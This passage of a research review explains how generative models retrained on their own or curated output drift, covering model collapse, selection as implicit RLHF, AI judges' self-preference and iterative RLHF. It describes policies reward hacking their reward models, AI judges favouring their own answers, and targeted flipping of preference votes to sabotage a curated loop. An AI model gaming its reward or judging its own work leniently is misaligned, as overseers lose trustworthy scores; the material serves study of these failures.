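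Experiments mostly gave the same result. With language models of 9 to 125 million parameters, test loss stayed flat or fell over the rounds under accumulation, but rose under replacement. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original text, a set of children's stories, so the test shows that a loop can stay close to its first dataset, whoever wrote it. With a model that generated pictures of faces, accumulation only slowed the damage. The pictures still varied in major features such as gender, but details such as glasses disappeared.

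Bertrand, Bose and colleagues (2023), in *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models*, proved that a fixed set of real data can be enough to keep retraining stable, without fresh data. Their theorem requires that the first model be close to the best possible one and that every round include a large enough share of real data. If the best possible model fits the data perfectly, retraining is stable when less than a third of the data is generated. This condition is sufficient but may not be necessary. In their experiments, one model remained stable on small pictures of objects when half the data was generated, while the same type of model needed a smaller share of generated data on faces. Hardt's equation has no such threshold because it assumes that each round of training finds the exact optimum.

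### How much human text is enough?

The web keeps old text and gains new text from people and models. Wang, Niu and Li (2026), in *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?*, analysed this case with limited samples. In each round, a developer adds new human data and new output from the latest model to the existing data, then retrains on all of it. The error after t rounds falls at least as fast as t^(−m), where m is the smaller of the human share of each addition and the rate p at which the method learns from clean data. In one borderline case, the bound gains a logarithmic factor.

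For example, p = 0.5 for a method whose error halves when it gets four times as much data. As long as people write more than half of each addition, AI text doesn't worsen this rate. If they write only 10%, the exponent drops to 0.1, the same as in Hardt's analysis. Methods that learn more slowly have a smaller p, so each addition can contain a larger share of AI text before it slows their learning further.

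The researchers also fine-tuned a 125-million-parameter GPT model on Wikipedia text for 50 rounds. With no human text, the variety of its output fell almost to zero and its predictions got worse. With 10% human text in each round, its output stayed varied and its predictions of unseen articles kept improving. This supports the general claim, but the theorem doesn't strictly apply to such models. Its assumptions exclude the cross-entropy loss that developers use to train language models, and the theorem doesn't cover selection, reward models or text that people and AI systems write together.

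Some theoretical results are less encouraging. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof by Dohmatob and colleagues that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can halt a model's improvement. This is consistent with the stability results, because a model can stop improving without getting worse. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) notes that even accumulation prevents collapse only under certain regularity conditions, which Barzilai and Shamir identified.

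Racca, Valko and Sanyal (2026) studied the worst case in *Language Generation with Replay*. In their game, an opponent reveals valid sentences of an unknown language one at a time, and a generator must eventually produce only new valid ones. The opponent may also replay the generator's earlier outputs, including its mistakes. Replay does no harm if a fixed number of distinct examples is enough for every language in the class. But when the number needed depends on the language, replay can make it impossible to guarantee success after any number of examples set for that language. The result shows that correct human examples don't by themselves guarantee recovery when the learner can't tell them from its own errors, though real web data don't come from an opponent.

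### Does the human signal stay put?

These guarantees all depend on a data source that models don't influence. Under Wang and colleagues' theorem, if the human data have a fixed bias, the loop converges to that bias as reliably as it would have converged to the truth. People who read chatbot text every day might start to write like chatbots, and then even text they wrote without help would have some of a model's habits.

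Written text can't show whether people are adopting AI-associated words themselves, because a rise in those words may come from pasted chatbot output. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) found that such words became more common in news writing while matched comparison words did not, but some of that news may itself be AI-written. Unscripted speech avoids this problem, and *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) found a moderate rise there for most of the words it tracked. It also cautioned that models may only be amplifying changes already under way.

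*Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) is the largest test, and its data now run to April 2026. The researchers transcribed about 737,000 hours of podcasts and kept only conversations that a classifier judged spontaneous. For each word that ChatGPT favours, they estimated how common it would have been without ChatGPT by combining other words with the same earlier trend.

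In science and technology podcasts, "delve" was about 44% above that estimate 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release. It was 9% above in a general sample and 7% below in sports podcasts. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common, though the rise was statistically credible for only 13 of them. The researchers repeated the analysis with earlier dates in place of the release date and found no comparable rise, which makes it less likely that the increase merely continued an existing trend.

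"Delve" then fell, and by the end of the data it was 35% below the estimate in the general sample. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" stayed up. *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era* (2026) lists several possible reasons for such reversals, including changes in people's habits, in prompts and in the models. Newer OpenAI models use "delve" less, and less exposure could explain a return to the old level, but a fall well below it suggests that speakers began to avoid the word once they associated it with AI. In Hardt's terms, feedback through people started positive for "delve" and then turned negative, while it stayed positive for other words. In *Writing in Symbiosis*, Doshi and Li (2025) found that some authors moved towards AI style, some moved away from it and some did not change.

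The human signal for a reward model is what people approve of, and people may use a word more often without liking it more. An experiment by Yakura and colleagues comes closer to measuring approval. They had 496 people play a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, participants described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. When asked to choose between the two words, they picked the chatbot's 63% of the time. Only 15 participants had noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary.

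Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 63% preference corresponds to a difference of about 0.53 points, more than the 0.41 in the maxim example. But people showed this preference for a picture label, minutes after exposure. It is unclear whether, or how much, years of reading chatbot answers would change how people judge whole answers. Yakura and colleagues conclude that human language can no longer serve as an "independent external anchor" for training. Their evidence supports this for some vocabulary in some groups of speakers, but not yet for judgements of quality.

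Hardt's theory allows for a moving human signal. If b stays below one by a fixed margin, the effect of the first model still fades, and if the signal settles, so do the scores. That result assumes the signal moves for reasons outside the loop. If people's approval rises with the present score, the increase acts as extra feedback. With s = 0.1 and b = 0.5, the bonus settles at 0.20. If approval also rises by 0.2 points for every point of the present score, the total feedback is 0.7 and the bonus settles at 0.33. If people react against the habit and approval falls by the same amount, the bonus settles at 0.14.

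Lasting changes in taste are more dangerous because they accumulate. Suppose readers start out indifferent to maxims and b = 0.5, but each round permanently raises their approval of maxims by a twentieth of the current bonus. The bonus falls from 0.40 to 0.08 in four rounds, so the quirk seems to be dying out. The bonus then rises again, eventually by more than 8% a round, and by then readers' own votes support it.

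## What changes when someone selects which AI text is kept?

Even if readers' tastes never change, people's choices affect which AI text stays on the web. Users discard many chatbot answers and post the ones they like, and other readers upvote, link to or copy some of those posts. A model trained on the surviving text also learns the preferences of the people who selected it. Ordinary retraining then works like training the model to maximize a reward, even though nobody has built a reward model.

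The process is easiest to see with images. Midjourney, an image generator, offers four pictures for each prompt, and the user picks one to enlarge. JourneyDB, a public dataset, contains only the enlarged pictures. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) worked out what a model eventually produces if it trains repeatedly on such choices.

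### Keeping the best of several outputs

In one model of curation, a generator produces K independent outputs and a person keeps one. Each output has a reward r and a weight w = e^r, and the chance of keeping it is its weight divided by the total weight of all K. With K = 2, this is the Bradley–Terry formula. The next generator learns to reproduce the kept outputs exactly, and the cycle repeats.

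Suppose a generator can give three answers to a question, and the person chooses between two at a time.

| Answer | Weight | Share at the start | After 1 round | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 50% | 39% | 6% | 0.1% |
| B | 2 | 30% | 33% | 25% | 5% |
| C | 4 | 20% | 28% | 69% | 95% |

The 28% for answer C has three parts. In 4% of pairs, both outputs are C, so C is certain to be kept. C is paired with A in 20% of cases and is kept in four-fifths of them, which adds 16%. It is paired with B in 12% of cases and is kept in two-thirds of them, which adds 8%. Answer B becomes more common at first because it is usually paired with A, then becomes less common once it is usually paired with C.

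With a very large K, one round multiplies each share by its weight and rescales the results to add up to 1. The shares would become 26%, 32% and 42%. This is the formula for the ideal policy with τ = 1, and Ferbach and colleagues show that t such rounds equal a single round of RLHF with τ = 1/t. Ten rounds would therefore equal one round of RLHF with τ = 0.1. A smaller K weakens the effect, because one round can never make an output more than K times as common.

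The proof that the reward rises is short when K = 2. If the two outputs have weights w₁ and w₂, the expected weight of the one that survives is

(w₁² + w₂²)/(w₁ + w₂) = (w₁ + w₂)/2 + (w₁ − w₂)²/(2(w₁ + w₂)).

The first term on the right is what a random choice would give. The second term is never negative, so selection raises the expected weight whenever the outputs differ in weight. On average, the gain is at least half the variance of the weights divided by the highest possible weight. For general K, the factor of one half becomes (K − 1)/K.

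The expected weight can't exceed the highest weight, so the gains must shrink to zero, and the variance must shrink with them. The share of outputs with the highest weight never falls, so the process ends with only those outputs. Variety can grow before it disappears. In the example, the variance rises from 1.29 to 1.57 over the first two rounds, while C is becoming less rare, and falls to 0.21 by the tenth.

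Ferbach and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. In each round, their generator made 50,000 pictures, and simulated choices selected 2,500 of them for retraining. When the reward was a classifier's probability that a picture showed an airplane, the generator was making almost only airplanes within ten rounds.

### A fixed share of human data

Mixing in human data stops this slide. Suppose a share λ of each round's training data is selected outputs and the rest comes from people, who give the three answers in the original proportions. Answer C then settles at 24% when λ = 30% and at 82% when λ = 90%. Without selection, C would stay at 20% in both cases, so selection affects where the loop settles as well as how fast it moves.

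Ferbach and colleagues proved a general limit for this case. They describe the mixture by a weight, but in terms of the AI share their result says that no output can become more than

(1 − λ)/(1 − Kλ)

times as common as in the human data, provided λ is below 1/K. The reason is that selection multiplies an output's share by at most K, and it acts on only a fraction λ of the data. The KL divergence from the human data is at most the logarithm of this factor. In the example with λ = 30% and K = 2, the factor is 1.75, so C could never exceed 35%.

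When people choose among four outputs, the guarantee holds only if the AI share is below 25%, which is less than the higher estimate of 33% for English web pages. Above 25%, the theorem gives no limit, but the loop may still settle, as it does in the example at 90%.

A second CIFAR-10 experiment shows both outcomes. This time the reward was the classifier's confidence, whatever class it predicted. When the generator trained only on selected outputs, the proportions of the ten classes became increasingly uneven, presumably because the classifier is more confident about some classes than others. When two-thirds of the data were real pictures, the proportions stayed roughly even, and the average reward still rose before levelling off.

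### What does "provably optimize human preferences" promise?

According to the theorem, the loop will maximize whatever reward describes the selectors' choices. If people post an answer because it attracts clicks, the loop maximizes clicks. The selectors may also be an unusual group. Ferbach and colleagues cite a warning from the documentation of one dataset of rated AI images that its raters were mostly from Western, educated and rich societies.

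The proof also assumes that the reward stays the same in every round, that data is unlimited, and that the generator fits the data perfectly. Like reward training, selection only reweights what the first generator could already write. Without human data, nothing restrains the optimization, so many rounds of selection can over-optimize for upvotes, which only approximate what people want.

A habit that nobody likes can spread under these assumptions too. The loop eventually keeps only the outputs with the highest reward, in the same proportions relative to each other as in the first generator. Suppose 10% of a chatbot's answers end with a maxim, but 40% of the answers with the best content do. If people select only for content, only the answers with the best content remain, and 40% of them end with a maxim. Since the remaining answers all have equally good content, selecting for content can't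 reduce the habit any further.

### Hostile selectors

Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, asked what happens if a competitor pays some users to choose badly. The honest users' expected weight still rises if the paid users' preferences correlate positively with theirs, but it may fall or fluctuate if the correlation is negative.

Crude sabotage, in which selectors reverse the honest odds in every pair, needs many people to work. In the three-answer example, honest selection raises the expected weight by 0.27 in the first round. If 20% of the selectors are saboteurs, the gain is still 0.16, and it disappears only when they reach 50%.

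Sabotage does more damage when the attacker chooses which preference labels to flip than when the flips are random. Wei and Zhang designed algorithms that make this choice so that the resulting preferences oppose the honest ones without looking suspiciously different. In the CIFAR-10 test, simulated users ranked the ten classes, with airplanes first, and the attacker flipped 20% of the preference pairs. The generator ended up producing mostly the lowest-ranked classes. Flipping a random 20% did less damage, although the results varied a lot between runs. After a single round, the average reward on a scale from 1 to 10 was 6.36 with honest selection and between 5.47 and 5.65 under the different targeted attacks.

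Adding real pictures did not repair the damage, because it moved the output towards the even mix of classes in the real data rather than the classes that users preferred. More human-written text can't replace honest votes for a reward model either, because it shows what people write rather than which text they would choose. Removing suspicious votes is not a simple remedy, because it could also remove the real preferences of minorities.

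The test used pictures and simulated users, and the attacker knew how many flips would succeed, so it doesn't show how easily someone could do this on a real forum. It does show that the proportion of bad votes is a poor measure of the harm they can do.

### Models that learn from one another

When many companies' models learn from the same web, they become more alike even without selection. *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (Wei, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) represents the models as a network in which each one learns from its own human data and from the others' output.

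Suppose AI data makes up a share λ of each model's training data and is drawn equally from all models. The AI data is then the same for every model, and only the remaining share, 1 − λ, is the model's own human data. Differences between models are therefore multiplied by 1 − λ, and the variance between them by (1 − λ)². The models keep 45% of the variance in their human data when the AI share is 33%, and 1% when it is 90%. In tests with four image generators, diversity generally fell as the AI share and the number of connections between them grew.

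The network can also become unstable if a disturbance grows as it passes from model to model and back to where it began. One such cycle is enough, even if all the other connections are weak.

Learning from other models also has benefits. In *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?*, Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2026) trained two copies of a small Llama model, one on science questions and one on school mathematics. Over 15 generations, each copy trained half on its original data and half on new text from both. Each copy's prediction error on its own subject hardly changed, while its error on the other's subject fell, from 2.0 to 1.4 for one copy and from 3.7 to 3.0 for the other. But the copies' answers to science questions also became more alike, and their similarity score rose from 0.73 to 0.88.

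The people who select one model's output may want something different from the users of another model. In *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026) proved that two models that share curated data still converge if enough of the data is real. However, adding more curated data for one model can make that model worse by its own users' standards.

For example, suppose that people select accurate and concise answers from a first model, and that each round of selection raises its accuracy by 1 point and lowers its detail by 1 point. A second model learns from these answers, and the first then learns from the second. After both steps, half of any change in accuracy and 80% of any change in detail remain, and each point of lost detail also lowers accuracy by half a point. The first model's accuracy is 1 point above its starting level after the first round, but it is below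 that level by the fifth round and eventually settles 3 points below it.

Zhang and colleagues give a numerical example with a similar reversal, but retraining would never reach its stable point. Each round trip between the example's two models multiplies a disturbance in one direction by 1.64, so the models would move away from that point.

Their image experiment is better evidence. It paired a generator whose users liked warm colours with one whose users liked cool colours. Both trained on half real and half curated pictures, until the researchers raised the first generator's curated share to 60%. This increased its users' reward when at most 30% of its AI pictures came from the other generator, but lowered it in a setting where that share was higher. The researchers also tested two small language models, one that summarized articles and one that paraphrased short texts. Training on each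 other's data hardly changed either model's performance on its own task, so the drop in reward has appeared with pictures of opposing styles but not yet with text.

### Selection of users

Selection can also determine which questions a model gets. If a chatbot serves some people badly, they may stop using it, and later training data will contain fewer of their questions. In *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) combined this effect with training on a model's own answers. They had no data on real users who left, so they reduced one group's share of the prompts by a set amount each round.

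In one task, models continued news articles. The initial data contained 3,000 left-leaning and 2,000 right-leaning articles, and the left-leaning share of the data then fell each round. A classifier judged the models' continuations of a balanced set of 1,000 articles. The table gives the percentage of Llama 3.1 8B's continuations that it labelled right-leaning. An unbiased model would score about 50%.

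| How the researchers trained each new model | At the start | After 3 rounds with real text | After 3 rounds with the model's own text |
|---|---|---|---|
| By continuing to train the previous one | 55.9% | 59.8% | 71.4% |
| By starting again from the base model | 55.9% | 60.9% | 64.9% |

The changing mix of articles accounts for 4 or 5 points of the increase, since that much also occurred with real text. Training on the model's own text added about 12 points when each model built on the last, but only 4 when each started afresh. A developer who keeps fine-tuning the same model may therefore see a bias grow faster than one who starts afresh each time.

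Wang and colleagues call this first measure preference bias. They also measured disparate bias, the gap in accuracy between easy and hard mathematics problems. That gap narrowed mainly because the models got worse at mathematics overall, so the narrowing was not a gain in fairness.

Keeping all earlier data slowed the growth of preference bias on the news task but did not reverse it. Deliberate selection worked better. The researchers generated four continuations per article, scored them for fluency and similarity to the original continuation, and drew more examples from the shrinking group. Selection can therefore also counteract a bias, if the selection rule uses information that the loop has not distorted.

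### When the selector is an AI system

Suppose the first reward model in the maxim example, with its mistaken bonus of 0.41 points for maxims, selects which answers are kept. If it picks one answer from each pair and each new model learns only from those picks, the share of answers with a maxim rises from 10% to 11.8% after one round and passes 50% in the twelfth.

Estimates of such biases in real AI judges depend on how researchers measure them. A judge that gives its own answers high scores may simply write good answers. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) and *Play Favorites* (2025) therefore compare a judge's scores with those from an independent standard, such as human experts, and count only the excess as bias.

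*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) used criteria that a program can check, such as whether a text contains commas or code passes a test. Looking only at outputs that failed a criterion, it measured how much more often a judge wrongly passed its own output than that of unrelated models. On code, the ratio was 1.34 for Llama 4 Maverick, 1.78 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 20 for GPT-5. GPT-5 judged 97% of all the tests correctly, so its ratio compares rare mistakes. On simple writing instructions, most judges had ratios only slightly above 1, and few of those differences were statistically significant.

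Taste may not explain all of this, because a model that fails a test by misreading the problem may misread it again as a judge. In a loop, the filter would keep the mistake whichever the cause.

On medical conversations, where the criteria are more subjective, self-preference shifted scores by up to 10 points, although several judges graded themselves more harshly than they graded others. Judges showed more self-preference when choosing between two answers, as in a preference pair, than when checking one answer against a list of criteria. A majority vote of five judges from different families reduced the bias but did not remove it.

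Other studies found smaller effects or none. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a Gemma judge favoured its own family by 3.8 percentage points more than other judges did, and a Llama judge by 2.6 points more, while a Qwen judge favoured its own by 2.8 points less. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removed writing style as a cue by having ten language models judge sets of story requirements that models had picked from a common pool. Self-preference disappeared when the judges didn't know who had made the selection. It returned when the researchers labelled a selection as the judge's own, even if the label was false.

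Web text rarely has such labels. If the judges' self-preference on web text depends on style, they would favour the kind of verbal habit that a feedback loop can spread.

An AI judge's preference for AI text in general could matter more than a preference for its own text. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) compared human and AI ratings of stories without revealing who wrote them. The AI judge's ratings differed significantly from people's on all 11 measures. It strongly favoured the AI-written stories and gave all of them perfect scores on several measures, including originality. Such a judge can't tell good AI stories from bad ones on those measures, but selecting with it can still remove human stories. If it always preferred AI text, and a developer used it to keep one text from each random pair, the AI share would rise from 33% to 55% after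 one pass.

This bias does not appear in every task. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) had one language model rewrite documents and another judge how relevant they were to a search query. The rewritten versions did not score higher than the originals, perhaps because relevance depends more on content than on style. *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025) found that people don't always prefer human writing, especially when they can't tell who wrote a text. An AI judge is therefore biased toward AI text only to the extent that it picks such text more often than people would.

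### Where a filtered loop ends

Filtering with an AI system or a program can greatly improve a model if the filter has access to the correct answers. In an arithmetic experiment, *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) trained a new model on 10 million generated examples, 50 times the size of the original training set. Without a filter, the new model did worse than the model that generated the examples. With a filter that measured how far each answer was from the correct one, accuracy nearly doubled.

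*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies filters that are partly wrong. The filter, called a verifier, has its own estimate of the correct model and accepts an example only if it is close enough to what that estimate predicts. Each new model trains only on accepted output from the previous one. The paper proves that, for linear regression, the models converge to the verifier's estimate.

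Suppose a model estimates a number whose true value is 2.3, while the verifier's estimate is 2. The first model's outputs follow a bell curve centered on 3 with a standard deviation of 1. The verifier accepts only outputs between 1 and 3. These average 2.28, and the next model's outputs scatter around that value. The accepted outputs average 2.08 in the second round and 2.02 in the third. The first round almost eliminates the model's error, but later rounds introduce most of the verifier's error of 0.3. With a filter twice as wide, the averages are 2.72, 2.53 and 2.40. The model then stays close to the true value for longer but still ends up at 2.

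A developer who stopped after one or two rounds would conclude that the filter works well. Yi and colleagues also found large early gains with a model that generates handwritten digits. The model started from 500 real images, and after 40 filtered rounds its digits looked about as good as those of a model trained on all 60,000 images. Without the filter, quality collapsed. The results of a test in which a small language model summarized news articles also fit the theory.

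The result depends on how the model makes new errors. In the example, each model learns only the average and then adds new scatter around it, so the filter can keep pulling the average towards 2. If the model instead reproduced the accepted outputs exactly, as in the theory of Ferbach and colleagues, every output would pass the filter after the first round and nothing more would change. Real language models probably fall in between, since they learn the variety in their training text but also add errors. A pass-or-fail filter might then move them only part of the way to its target, while a judge that ranks outputs would keep pushing them towards whatever it scores highest.

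## What happens when a reward model is retrained on the output of the policy it trains?

A fixed filter pulls a model towards the filter's own errors. When the filter is a reward model, the standard remedy is iterative RLHF, in which developers collect judgements of the current policy's answers, retrain the reward model on those judgements, train the policy again and repeat. The whole feedback loop then runs inside one company, without passing through the web.

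Two studies seem to disagree about whether retraining the reward model on the policy's output works. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) argue in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* that it can fail through "alignment collapse", in which the policy ends up writing poor answers that score well. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) found in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* that over-optimization mostly shrank from round to round.

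### The term that ordinary training leaves out

Gauthier and colleagues treat the loop as a Stackelberg game, a model from economics in which a leader commits to a choice and a follower responds. The policy is the leader and the reward model is the follower, because developers retrain the reward model on answers the policy has already produced.

Suppose a small change to the policy makes it write more maxims. Its average score changes partly because the current reward model scores the new answers differently from the old ones. It also changes because the next reward model will learn from the new answers:

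total change in score = direct effect + (effect of the answers on the next reward model × effect of that reward model on the score).

Ordinary RLHF algorithms compute only the direct effect and ignore the effect that comes through retraining the reward model. Gauthier and colleagues call this second effect parameter steering.

Influence functions, a tool from statistics, estimate how far and in which direction a model's parameters would move if one training example counted slightly more. For example, a very crude reward model might give every answer the same score, the average of its training ratings. If it had been trained on 99 ratings of 2, adding a rating of 4 would raise that score from 2 to 2.02. In a larger model, the parameters move in the direction that reduces the loss on the example, but they move less where the total loss curves steeply, because moving further would quickly increase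 the loss on the other data.

A policy trained on the total change would in effect maximize

effective reward = r(x, y) + g · I(x, y).

Here r(x, y) is the reward model's current score for answer y to prompt x, and I(x, y) is the influence of that answer on the reward model. The direction g is the change in the reward model's parameters that would raise the policy's average score fastest. The product g · I is therefore positive if training on the answer would make the next reward model score the policy higher on average, and negative if it would make it score the policy lower.

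This term discourages the policy from exploiting errors as long as the labels are accurate. If people give an overrated answer its true rating, the next reward model will lower its score, and usually the scores of similar answers too. A simplified version, which Gauthier and colleagues use in practice, makes this explicit. With a squared loss, it adds

−(r − U) × (sensitivity of the score to training),

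where U is the answer's true value, and multiplies this by an adjustable weight. Suppose one answer scores 3.0 but is worth 2.0, and another scores 2.8 but is worth 3.0. If weight times sensitivity is 0.4 for both, their effective rewards are 2.6 and 2.88, so the better answer now wins.

The exact formula offers less protection than this example suggests. It favours any answer that would make the next reward model give the policy higher scores, whether or not those scores are warranted. If the labels share the reward model's mistake, retraining won't lower the score, so the term adds no penalty.

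### Simulations with a known best answer

The clearest result is a proof about a linear reward model, which scores an answer by multiplying each of its features by a weight and adding the results. Suppose the model starts with a weight of 1 for usefulness and 0.4 for maxims, and the policy always gives the answer with the highest score after a penalty on large feature values. The policy then produces usefulness and maxims in the ratio 1 to 0.4. Labels for these answers show only whether the mixture as a whole is overrated or underrated, so retraining multiplies both weights by the same number. Their ratio never changes, even though every label is accurate.

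Hardt's equation for retraining does not cover this case, because it requires at least a few examples of every kind of answer, and the data here include no useful answers without maxims. A policy with some randomness would produce a few such answers.

Gauthier and colleagues also simulated a loop with a small neural network as the reward model. Each "answer" was a point with ten coordinates, and one known point had the highest true quality, 10. In each of 4,000 rounds, the policy took 15 small steps towards a higher score. The reward model then trained on the 50 newest samples, which covered the last ten rounds. Under ordinary training, the policy first moved towards the best point and then drifted away from it. With the correction, which used the true quality, the policy reached the best point. The pattern held across five random seeds.

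In ordinary training, widening the reward model's two hidden layers from 32 to 256 units largely eliminated the collapse. Keeping every sample since the start also brought the policy close to the best point, but keeping only the last 500 did not reliably help. A small network that sees only recent data probably fits the region around the current policy and becomes less accurate elsewhere, and the policy then moves to wherever the scores have become too high.

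The theory assumes strong convexity, which did not hold at any of the 81 points checked in the simulation. The simplified correction still pointed in nearly the same direction as the correction that used the full curvature calculation, with an average cosine similarity of 0.96.

### A test with language models

For a more realistic test, Gauthier and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta, on 500 prompts. The policy wrote eight short answers to each prompt. The ordinary method selected the highest-scoring answer, while the corrected methods added the steering term before selecting. The policy then learned to imitate the selected answer, and the reward model learned from a comparison of that answer with a reference answer.

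One corrected method calculated its correction from the true preferences. The other estimated the reward model's error from how the model's scores had changed at the latest update, and it got the sign of the error right about 93% of the time. A larger language model then judged the trained policies' answers to 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

| Method compared with ordinary iterative RLHF | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
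|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction with access to true preferences | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Correction without access | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |

The 63.2% probably overstates the value of foresight. That method used the true preferences to select answers, so it would have had an advantage even if the reward model had never changed again. The method without access to those preferences is the fairer test, but the evidence for its lead is weak. The reported p-value of 0.029 comes from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give 0.057. All these results come from one training run per method.

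The setup also limits what the test can show about ordinary RLHF. The researchers trained only the last layer of the reward model, so it could reweight the features it already had but not learn new ones. Their simulations suggest that this restriction makes collapse more likely. The "true preferences" came from a frozen copy of the starting policy, which favoured whichever answer it found more probable, whereas the final comparison depended on truthfulness. Beating ordinary training also doesn't show that ordinary training made the model worse than it was at the start.

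### Four rounds with a stand-in for people

Wolf and colleagues ran the loop in fewer, much larger rounds. In each of four rounds, the current policy answered 1,000 instructions twice, and a 7-billion-parameter "gold" reward model chose between the answers in place of people. They trained a new 70-million-parameter reward model on these choices, then trained a 410-million-parameter policy against it for 6,000 steps. They ran most versions with eight random seeds.

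They set the strength of the KL penalty, τ, to 0.0001. Under the formula for the ideal policy, a bonus of 0.001 points would multiply the odds of a habit by about 22,000, so the penalty offered almost no protection against over-optimization.

In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy had moved far from its starting model. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the original model kept a positive gold score at the same distance. The gap between the reward model's scores and the gold scores narrowed with each round, but improvement slowed after about three rounds. Some over-optimization remained in every version.

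Reward models did best when trained on the comparisons from all rounds. By the fourth round, this gave them four times as much data as the newest round alone. A sample from all rounds that was the same size as the newest round's data was only slightly better than that data, so most of the benefit probably came from the amount of data rather than its variety. Averaging the reward models from several rounds was no better than using the latest one, although it helped more when the reward models had 160 million parameters.

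Restarting the policy from the original model in each round was the most reliable approach. Policies that continued from the previous round over-optimized again in the second round and never recovered. Their average gold scores were no higher than zero in the third and fourth rounds. Starting from a blend of the old policy and its own starting point led to steady improvement on average, but runs that had over-optimized badly did not recover.

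Theory helps explain why restarting works. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) studies repeated training on known preferences, with the reference model updated to match the latest policy fully, partly or not at all. If it is updated fully and people's preferences form a consistent ranking, each round adds to the top answer's advantage until the policy gives only that answer.

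The share of maxims compounded in the same way when each round started from the previous round's policy. Restarting each round from the original model would hold the share at 20%. Starting from a reference halfway between the original model and the latest policy in log-odds would make it level off at 36%.

Chen and colleagues also found that the loop can cycle forever if preferences are circular, so that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. A fixed reference and some data from outside the current policy lessen both problems.

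### Do the two studies conflict?

They mostly describe different conditions.

| | Gauthier and colleagues | Wolf and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 4,000 rounds in the simulation, about 125 small updates with language models | 4 large rounds |
| Data for the reward model | The newest samples | Best results with all comparisons so far |
| Reward model | A small network, or only the last layer of a larger one | A small language model, refitted from the same base each round |
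| Policy | Continues from where it was | Best results after restarting from the original |

The two studies agree where their conditions overlap. Keeping all the data and using a larger reward model helped in both. Wolf and colleagues also saw something like a collapse when the policy continued from one round to the next. The benefit of keeping old data is also consistent with Farina and Perdomo's regret analysis.

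Wolf and colleagues' algorithm also ignored the policy's effect on later reward models, yet over-optimization declined. Ignoring that effect is therefore not enough to cause a collapse. The reward model must also be unable to learn or retain the corrections in the labels. However, four rounds are too few to rule out a slow drift like the one in the 4,000-round simulation.

Wolf and colleagues point out that the convergence theorem for performative prediction gives no guarantee here, because a small change in scores can greatly alter the policy that maximizes them.

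### Errors that retraining leaves behind

Gauthier and colleagues give two accounts of how the loop goes wrong. In the first, retraining reinforces the error that the policy exploits. In the second, retraining corrects that error, but by then the policy is exploiting a new one. Separate evidence supports each account.

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) found that new errors replaced old ones. They trained a 35-billion-parameter model to write a counsellor's replies, using a reward model based on clinical psychologists' preferences. The reward model's score kept rising, but results on a separate test of mental-health conversations peaked and then fell. The share of replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. In a second task, with a reward model trained on people's preferences between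 stories, almost every story ended up containing the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

The researchers then retrained the reward model on the original 30,000 comparisons plus about 15,000 new ones that penalized the habits they had found in the counselling replies. Its accuracy on held-out comparisons barely changed, from 78.5% to 78.6%. A new policy trained against it improved and then declined as before, but most of its habits were different. One retraining can't show whether repeating the process would eventually eliminate the reward model's errors. The new comparisons may also have preserved some errors, because every preferred answer in them had scored well under the old reward model.

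*Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) studied an error that retraining reinforced. The experiment started from a model whose better answers tended to contain an irrelevant word. When two answers were otherwise similar, the language model that stood in for human judges chose the one without the word 79% of the time. But it also preferred better answers, and since those tended to contain the word, the reward model learned to reward the word along with the quality.

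The researchers pooled the comparisons from all rounds and restarted the policy each time, as had worked best for Wolf and colleagues. In each of the first three rounds, training still pushed the share of answers with the word towards 100%. The increase was slower in the fourth round and much smaller in the fifth. By then, many of the added comparisons had the word in both answers, so they did not train the reward model to favour it. The policy's answers also improved more slowly in the fifth round. Pooling data and restarting the policy therefore do little in early rounds to prevent a habit that the judgements appear to support.

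### What carries over to the open web

A closed pipeline can collect new labels for exactly the answers that its policy has begun to overproduce. On the web, those answers come back months later, if at all, and by then the policy may already have exploited the reward model. *CoRe* (2026), a study of video generators, found that a generator needed only a few hundred updates to reach a region where a fixed reward model gave uniformly high scores that no longer reflected quality. Web data can therefore correct a later reward model, but they arrive too late to correct the policy that exploited the earlier one, and that policy's text is already in the archives.

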